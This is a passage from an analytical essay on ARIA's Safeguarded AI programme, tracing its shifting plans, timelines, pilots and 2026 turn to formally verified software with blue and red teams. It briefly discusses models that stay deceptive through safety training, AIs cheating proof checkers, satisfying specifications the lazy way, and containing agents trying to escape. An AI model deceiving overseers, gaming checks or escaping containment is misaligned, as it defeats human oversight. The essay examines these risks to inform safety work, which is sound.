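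Resilience also has no obvious end point. In the 2022 plan, the pivotal process would end the danger, and in the 2024 plan, the defences would become good enough to release superhuman agents. Ammann doesn't say how much resilience would be enough. Secure software would not protect against an engineered biological virus.

She expects the application teams to produce verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now. She also expects the open toolkit to let other people build more of these systems, and the results to change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable.

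That last effect is what remains of the 2024 plan to win people over. Ammann no longer expects it to lead to an agreement between states, and she writes that this kind of influence "compounds slowly but durably". That slow pace doesn't fit well with a programme that changed course because AI was advancing so fast.

### The dates

The plans had very different timetables:

| Source | What was to happen | When |
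|---|---|---|
| 2023 explanation | Early research and small experiments | Third quarter of 2023 |
| 2023 explanation | First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| 2023 explanation | AI companies formally agree to invest more in the architecture | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest |
| 2023 explanation | An international consortium starts building it | By 2029 |
| 2024 thesis | The safe path ends the acute risk period | In about 10 years, and in less than 15 |
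| 2026 thesis | The programme ends | End of 2027 |
| 2026 thesis | Frontier models may or may not still be steerable | Through 2030 |

The 2023 schedule, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, was for a project moving as fast as possible. The most important stage was the agreement among AI companies. To get it, the project would need introductions to their chief executives, a clear request and a public position paper backed by famous names. Planning for the consortium was to start in 2024. The consortium had to be a credible prospect by 2029, so that people who wanted faster AI progress wouldn't see the plan as a way of slowing it down.

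One of the explanation's co-authors checked progress about two years later. He thought Dalrymple had jumped almost directly to the companies' agreement by winning ARIA's money and publishing a position paper with Bengio among its authors. He judged the project on track politically but not technically, since most of the early experiments hadn't happened. His political judgment was generous, because the agreement was supposed to come from AI companies, and a grant from one government's research agency doesn't commit them to anything.

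The 2024 horizon is much longer. Counting from the end of the programme, 10 years runs to late 2037 and 15 years to late 2042. Anyone taking the safe path would have had to keep superhuman AI inside verified systems throughout. In the August 2024 revision, Dalrymple wrote that ARIA's research could open new approaches to safety and governance within 3 to 10 years, long before the safe path was likely to be complete.

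In 2026 Ammann gives no date for when the danger will end. She plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious goal as AI improves, and asks whether the programme should open another call for applications in 2027, its last year. If the programme succeeds, she expects other people to build the most important applications after it closes.

### From untrustworthy models to steerable ones

Kolly and Segerie listed two assumptions behind the 2022 plan. The first was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model to give answers that people rate highly), or some variation of it, would not be enough to align large language models. The second was that researchers wouldn't be able to work out what an arbitrary trained network was doing by examining its internals. Both assumptions favoured a design that would be safe even if the AI inside it was not.

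Dalrymple still held this view in early 2024. He wrote that existing safety methods have serious limitations and that people can't rely on them, even in combination. He cited work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on language models that stayed deceptive through safety training. He also pointed out that users can build a released model into larger systems that no one has tested. The 50% accident risk in his game is consistent with this view.

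By the end of 2025 Dalrymple had changed his mind about how hard alignment is. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he proposes that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models came to understand what it means to be good. He thinks they no longer merely mirror human values. He calls goodness a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that fits the world so well that any capable learner would tend to find it.

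He says that between 1999 and 2012 he thought an AI better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. Between 2016 and 2023 he thought that programs like AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without learning any ethics, were strong evidence against this. He still accepts that an AI can be skilled at strategy without being moral. But he now thinks that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. In his view, this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

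Dalrymple and Alfour also discussed AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything within five minutes. Dalrymple thought it would be good to have, but only if the AI's morality became more robust to match, so that nobody could push it into bad behaviour with clever prompts. He gave the same answer about robots that build more robots. Asked whether AI that improves itself without supervision would be good to have, he said yes without adding a condition.

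This is very different from the 2022 plan, in which people would discard whatever the AI had learned about the world if they couldn't understand it. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov argued that either Dalrymple was wrong and language models had fooled someone who understood the danger unusually well, or he was right and researchers had basically solved technical alignment.

Vendrov's choice leaves out a third possibility, that alignment is easier than people feared but still not easy enough. One commenter doubted that anyone could have enough evidence that AI's current good behaviour would survive a major change in how developers build it. This objection is serious because behaviour so far is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Another commenter asked whether Dalrymple's view implied that the best language models are already better than people at moral philosophy. That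 would be a useful test if people could agree on how to judge it.

His new view also undermines the case for cooperation in his game. If alignment is much easier than he thought, the game's 50% accident risk is probably too high, and below about 34% cooperation is no longer rational even on his ten-year path. Persuading people that frontier models are good also gives them less reason to wait for verified ones.

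Neither Dalrymple in ARIA's interview nor Ammann in the 2026 thesis gives easier alignment as a reason for changing the programme. In that interview Dalrymple still recommended a small trusted checker because it is hard for an AI to cheat, so he was still planning for models that would try to cheat.

Ammann is more cautious about the models than Dalrymple is in the debate. But when she asks whether alignment methods will "continue to generalise" and whether frontier models will "remain" steerable, she assumes that the methods work reasonably well now. The 2022 plan did not assume this.

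If the answer turns out to be no, the checker will still reject incorrect proofs, but the programme will have lost the workers it relies on to write correct ones.

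## Applications: from power grids to verified software

The top-level policy of 2022 might have built infrastructure across the whole planet. In August 2024, Dalrymple invited proposals for applications that would fit inside one industry. His stretch goal was for a company running, say, a power network or a railway to be using a planning tool or controller from the programme in its daily work by 2028. ARIA has since set that goal aside, and its new funding for applications goes to proving that software is secure, a field Dalrymple had deliberately left out in 2024.

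### Choosing an industry

Dalrymple expected a suitable industry to have seven properties. The island's grid does well on most of them:

| Property | What it means | The island's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable | The same problem comes in easy and hard versions | One turbine and one battery, then ten islands joined by cables |
| Known in principle | The difficulty is the number of moving parts, not unsolved science | Engineers understand how supply and demand change the frequency |
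| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting measurements don't ruin the prediction | The controller halves any deviation every second, so early errors fade |
| In need of trust | Unreliability is what keeps AI out at present | A mistake could black out the hospital |
| Free of bias, or with a plan to deal with it | The model won't copy and amplify an unfair pattern in its data | Meter readings are fairly safe if every district has meters |
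| Valuable | Full use would be worth billions of pounds | One island is too small, but a national grid qualifies |
| Already managed somehow | People can compare the new method with an existing one | The old controller |

These conditions exclude many of the hard cases that critics of formal verification had raised. A new virus, for example, would not meet them because the science is unfinished. Some of Dalrymple's own examples would also have trouble meeting them. Tiny errors in the starting measurements soon spoil a weather forecast, and a long-term research plan depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. He described the list as areas that ARIA was exploring, so he may have expected to drop some.

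Choosing the applications carefully made success more likely, but also weaker evidence for the 2022 design, which would often have had to work where the science is unsettled.

Dalrymple considered verified software but rejected it as an application. He thought it suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, because the rules of the programming language already provide most of what a world model would. But ARIA's job is to change people's minds about what is possible or valuable, and he judged that AI researchers already believed verified software was both possible and valuable. He asked verified software companies to get in touch about physical problems just beyond what their methods could handle.

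### The nine pilots

In the first phase, ARIA offered £5.4m for about ten teams and funded nine, in sectors including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. The AI tools didn't exist yet, so the teams were to write models and specifications by hand. They were also to find out what customers needed, gather data, and design tests for future controllers. Each team had to produce a "curriculum" of problems, from simple to complicated. Dalrymple planned to use these as benchmarks for the whole programme and promised that ARIA would tailor its AI systems to them.

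The University of Oxford led two of the nine projects. SAGEflex, led by the engineer Thomas Morstyn, deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. Slightly changing when people use them could free up as much energy as several large power plants, but a single central controller couldn't manage them all. The team is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn to make their own decisions while working together. Grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

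The island shows why those guarantees are hard to provide. Its battery responds to each hertz of deviation with 50 kilowatts, which halves the deviation every second. If four neighbours install batteries with the same policy and the same proof, the five batteries together respond five times as strongly, so each second the deviation goes from x to x − 2.5x, or −1.5x. A deviation of 0.1 hertz becomes −0.15, then 0.225, then −0.34, then 0.51. The grid passes its limit in four seconds, even if the forecasts are perfect.

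Each proof assumed that the rest of the grid would be off by at most 10 kilowatts, but at a frequency deviation of 0.1 hertz, the other four batteries contribute 20 kilowatts. A guarantee for SAGEflex therefore has to cover the devices together, or at least include a check of each one's assumptions against what the others do. The team set out to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions.

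The other Oxford project, led by the computer scientists Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, deals with AI that runs business processes. It uses PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models whose steps happen by chance. For example, if a hospital referral has a 1% chance of going missing at each of five handovers, about 4.9% of referrals never arrive. PRISM can also handle processes with loops and choices, where such calculations would be very laborious by hand. The project aims to calculate limits on such probabilities for automated systems and compare them with safety benchmarks.

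The university announced these aims when the projects began. The project with the best-documented findings is SAILS, which the start-up HASH ran on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses. In May 2026 Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's founder, wrote that the company was working with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms to test and deploy its tools, and was looking for partners in other industries.

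The interviews are evidence that people in the industry will talk seriously about such tools, which was part of the first phase's purpose. They don't show that a verified system runs a supply chain better than the current one. Vilkinsons describes proofs of safety as something HASH is excited to add to its platform, so that work was evidently unfinished. HASH also has a commercial interest, because it sells this kind of software.

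The pilots lost most of their intended users while they were still running. Their benchmark problems were meant for the Machine Learning organisation, which ARIA cancelled in 2025, and for the larger application teams that were to follow. The people building the programme's languages and tools can still use the problems. HASH works on both the pilots and the tools, since it now also leads the part of Tooling that deals with how people and AI work together.

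### Why ARIA cancelled the second phase

The second phase would have given a little over £8m to two to four full-time teams, each building a proof of concept and then a product. In early 2026 ARIA announced that the phase wouldn't go ahead, citing a reason related to access to AI.

The demonstrations were meant to introduce a safer alternative to the general chat service. A railway would receive a signalling controller and its proof without dealing directly with the model that produced them. ARIA changed this plan for the same reason it gave for its wider change of direction, that the public can now use high-risk models. Offering a railway a safer service doesn't stop others from using the riskier one.

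This is convincing as an argument about misuse. It could weaken if companies decided to withhold a later, more dangerous model, but ARIA had less than two years left and couldn't plan around that.

That argument is weaker against building controllers for industry. Dalrymple also wanted the applications to show that guaranteed safety has economic value. A railway operator that won't trust a chatbot with its signals has the same reason to want a proof whether or not the public can use the chatbot. It was still unclear whether guaranteed safety had economic value when ARIA cancelled the phase.

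Other reasons probably mattered more. The teams were to use tools from both Scaffolding and Machine Learning, and half of those tools were no longer coming. The teams would have started in 2026 and had to persuade a cautious industry to put a system into operation before the programme closed. ARIA also said the need was most urgent in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had argued that results come faster there. These are good reasons to change priorities even if nobody had shown that the industrial plan was wrong. ARIA let the nine pilots run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few of them.

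In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet. The island's grid would still benefit under this plan, but the proof would cover the connection between the control room and the battery instead of the battery's behaviour.

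### What a proof used to cost

This left ARIA funding a field it had rejected in 2024 as too obviously possible. Ammann answers that objection in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 open letter inviting engineers to apply. She agrees that formal methods work in principle, but says they have never become standard in industry because they take too much time and expertise. On this account, ARIA now has to change people's view of what can be verified with reasonable effort.

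The best evidence that the method works is HACMS, a programme that the American research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers failed to break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

One of the components that held up was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of one or two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

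AI is reducing the work needed to produce verified software. ARIA's call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who coined the word "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and asked off-the-shelf language models to write a program for each, along with whatever the checker needed to confirm that the program was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus is a verifier for Rust, and Lean is a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. An automatic solver fills in many of the steps in Dafny and Verus, which probably explains part of the lower success rate in Lean.

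The 82% doesn't cover writing the specifications, which people still have to do, because the researchers gave the models finished ones. A system with many components also needs all of them to pass. If a program had 20 parts and a model had an independent 82% chance of succeeding on each, it would complete the whole program about 2% of the time. Real projects can retry failed parts, since a checker finds the failures at once, but some parts may fail on every attempt.

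Results from 2026 have gone well past the benchmark. The organisation that develops Lean used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Nearly every computer contains a copy of zlib. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. Claude's proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, published in October, went further in one respect, because they concern libraries that people already use, while the zlib proof covers a new version that somebody would have to install.

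These successes make ARIA's programme harder to justify, because its programme theses state that an ARIA programme should aim for something unlikely to happen without ARIA. Dalrymple dropped the Machine Learning award because AI companies were going to develop the abilities anyway, and the same companies are now verifying software at scale. ARIA's best reply is that it funds work the companies have less reason to do. Its teams have to protect specific pieces of critical infrastructure, publish their specifications, face an independent attacker, and persuade someone to use the result.

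### Eight weeks at a time

The call opened in May 2026 with £20m. ARIA wanted three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security-critical software, and one "red team" to try to break it. No organisation could do both. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving its main security properties. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, attacks the component for a week and writes a report. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

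In 2024 Dalrymple fixed his targets for several years, and AI overtook them, which disrupted the original plan. The short cycle is a response to that mistake and lets ARIA raise the target every two months. Allowing for planned breaks, about seven cycles fit between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027.

The budgets show how far ARIA expects AI to replace labour. A typical blue team of two to four people would put in 2.5 to 5 person-years over the whole period. To verify something as demanding as seL4, it would have to work about five to eleven times as fast as the seL4 team did. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.4m over seven cycles, which is about half of a typical award.

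ARIA's listed targets include equipment that an operator can add to the edge of an old industrial network without redesigning the network. They also include operating systems, browsers and cryptographic libraries, where a single secure component protects everything that relies on it. ARIA also wants to protect the computers that run AI models, so that customers can't see each other's data and nobody can steal the models' weights.

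Proof checkers are also on the list. The whole approach relies on a small trusted checker, and trusting it was easier to justify when people wrote the proofs. An AI that tries millions of proofs may stumble on a flaw that no person would have found, and the checker would then accept a false claim. Proving the checker sound would remove much of this risk, though people would still have to trust whatever checked that proof.

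ARIA has since chosen eight projects and committed £22m to them. It says that they cover both software and hardware, and that their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. A proof about how an agent is contained doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it would hold even if the agent were trying to get out. The Android work would test adoption, because a verified component is useful there only if phone makers ship it.

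The first cycle should have ended in late October, but ARIA hasn't yet reported results on its programme page. When it does, outsiders should be able to check them, because ARIA requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs. Teams keep ownership of the software, but if a team does nothing to bring it into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

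The red team may be stretched. ARIA expected it to deal with three to five blue teams at once, but even if the red team is one of the eight projects, that leaves seven blue teams. More may soon join, as Innovate UK Business Connect reports that ARIA reopened the call to blue teams in September and is due to decide on the next batch by 30 November. A team that starts in January 2027 would have time for about five cycles.

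### What a proof about software covers

ARIA's central argument is that defenders could have the advantage in what it calls pure cyber, where an attack consists only of data sent to a running system. Such an attack works by making a program behave in a way its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify every behaviour they intend and prove that the program does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

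Suppose the island's control room reaches the turbine and the battery over the internet. A program keeps a list of permitted pairs, such as the control room and the battery, and tells each device which others it may contact. The claim to prove is that every connected pair is on the list. The claim is true at the start because nothing is connected. The program checks the list before it adds a connection, so the claim stays true. When an engineer takes a pair off the list, the program must cut the connection in the same step. If it changes the list now and cuts the connection a minute later, the claim is false for that minute, so it cannot be proved.

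Everything that can happen to the network is a series of such steps, so the argument covers all of it, just as the 0.2 hertz limit covered every later second on the grid. The program's world model is the meaning of its instructions, so nobody has to estimate anything like the grid's forecast errors.

The switch to software avoids most of the objection that a proof applies only to a model, because a model of a program is much closer to the program than any model of a grid is to the grid. The model still isn't perfect, because the program runs on a processor, and manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose. ARIA points out that ambiguities in these documents come to light when two processors do different things. A compiler can also introduce a fault into correct source code. ARIA therefore wants teams to extend their proofs from the source code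 to the compiled program and eventually to the hardware.

Once the network is spread out, the specification depends on estimates again. A device that is switched off can't receive the update removing it from the list, so the specification has to state how long an old permission may last. The right delay depends on how the islanders use their network. One of ARIA's example projects is a program like this for WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted connections. The example assumes that the encryption works and that each device is registered to the right person. If the office registers a stranger's laptop as the chief engineer's, the program will connect it and the proof will still be correct.

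The zlib theorem can mislead in a different way. A program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy "compress, then decompress, and you get the original back". The theorem also doesn't cover speed, memory use, or what happens when the program receives a damaged file that it didn't create. The Lean team rewrote a real compression library, so it wasn't looking for the easiest way to satisfy the theorem. An AI given only the theorem to satisfy might take the easiest way, for the same reason that an AI told to spare the island's battery would pick the lazy policy.

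The red team is ARIA's main defence against such gaps, because it can attack the specification and the assumptions as well as the code. Like the ten thousand simulated evenings on the grid, one week of attacks can reveal a gap but can't establish that there are none. The red team has much less to search, though, since the proof has already dealt with everything the specification covers.

Even a perfect specification would not prevent most losses from cybercrime. ARIA excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or rely on measurements of the physical machine. It estimates that the remaining "pure cyber" attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and on that basis values a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more. That is the value of solving the whole problem everywhere, so it is a reason to work on the problem,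 not a forecast of what eight projects will achieve.

Ammann's case against relying on patches also applies partly to her own plan. She notes that AI helps attackers and defenders find bugs about equally well, but defenders then have to install each fix on old systems that can rarely be switched off. The owners of those systems would have to install a verified component under the same conditions, but they might do it once instead of every month, which is why ARIA favours components that fit into existing systems. They would still need to update the component when the surrounding system changed, and somebody would have to update its proof.

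For the island, a verified connection would keep outsiders from sending commands to the battery, but it would still deliver a bad command from the island's own controller without error. The work of proving that the controller's commands are safe is now mostly left to a few of the first-phase teams and their industrial partners.
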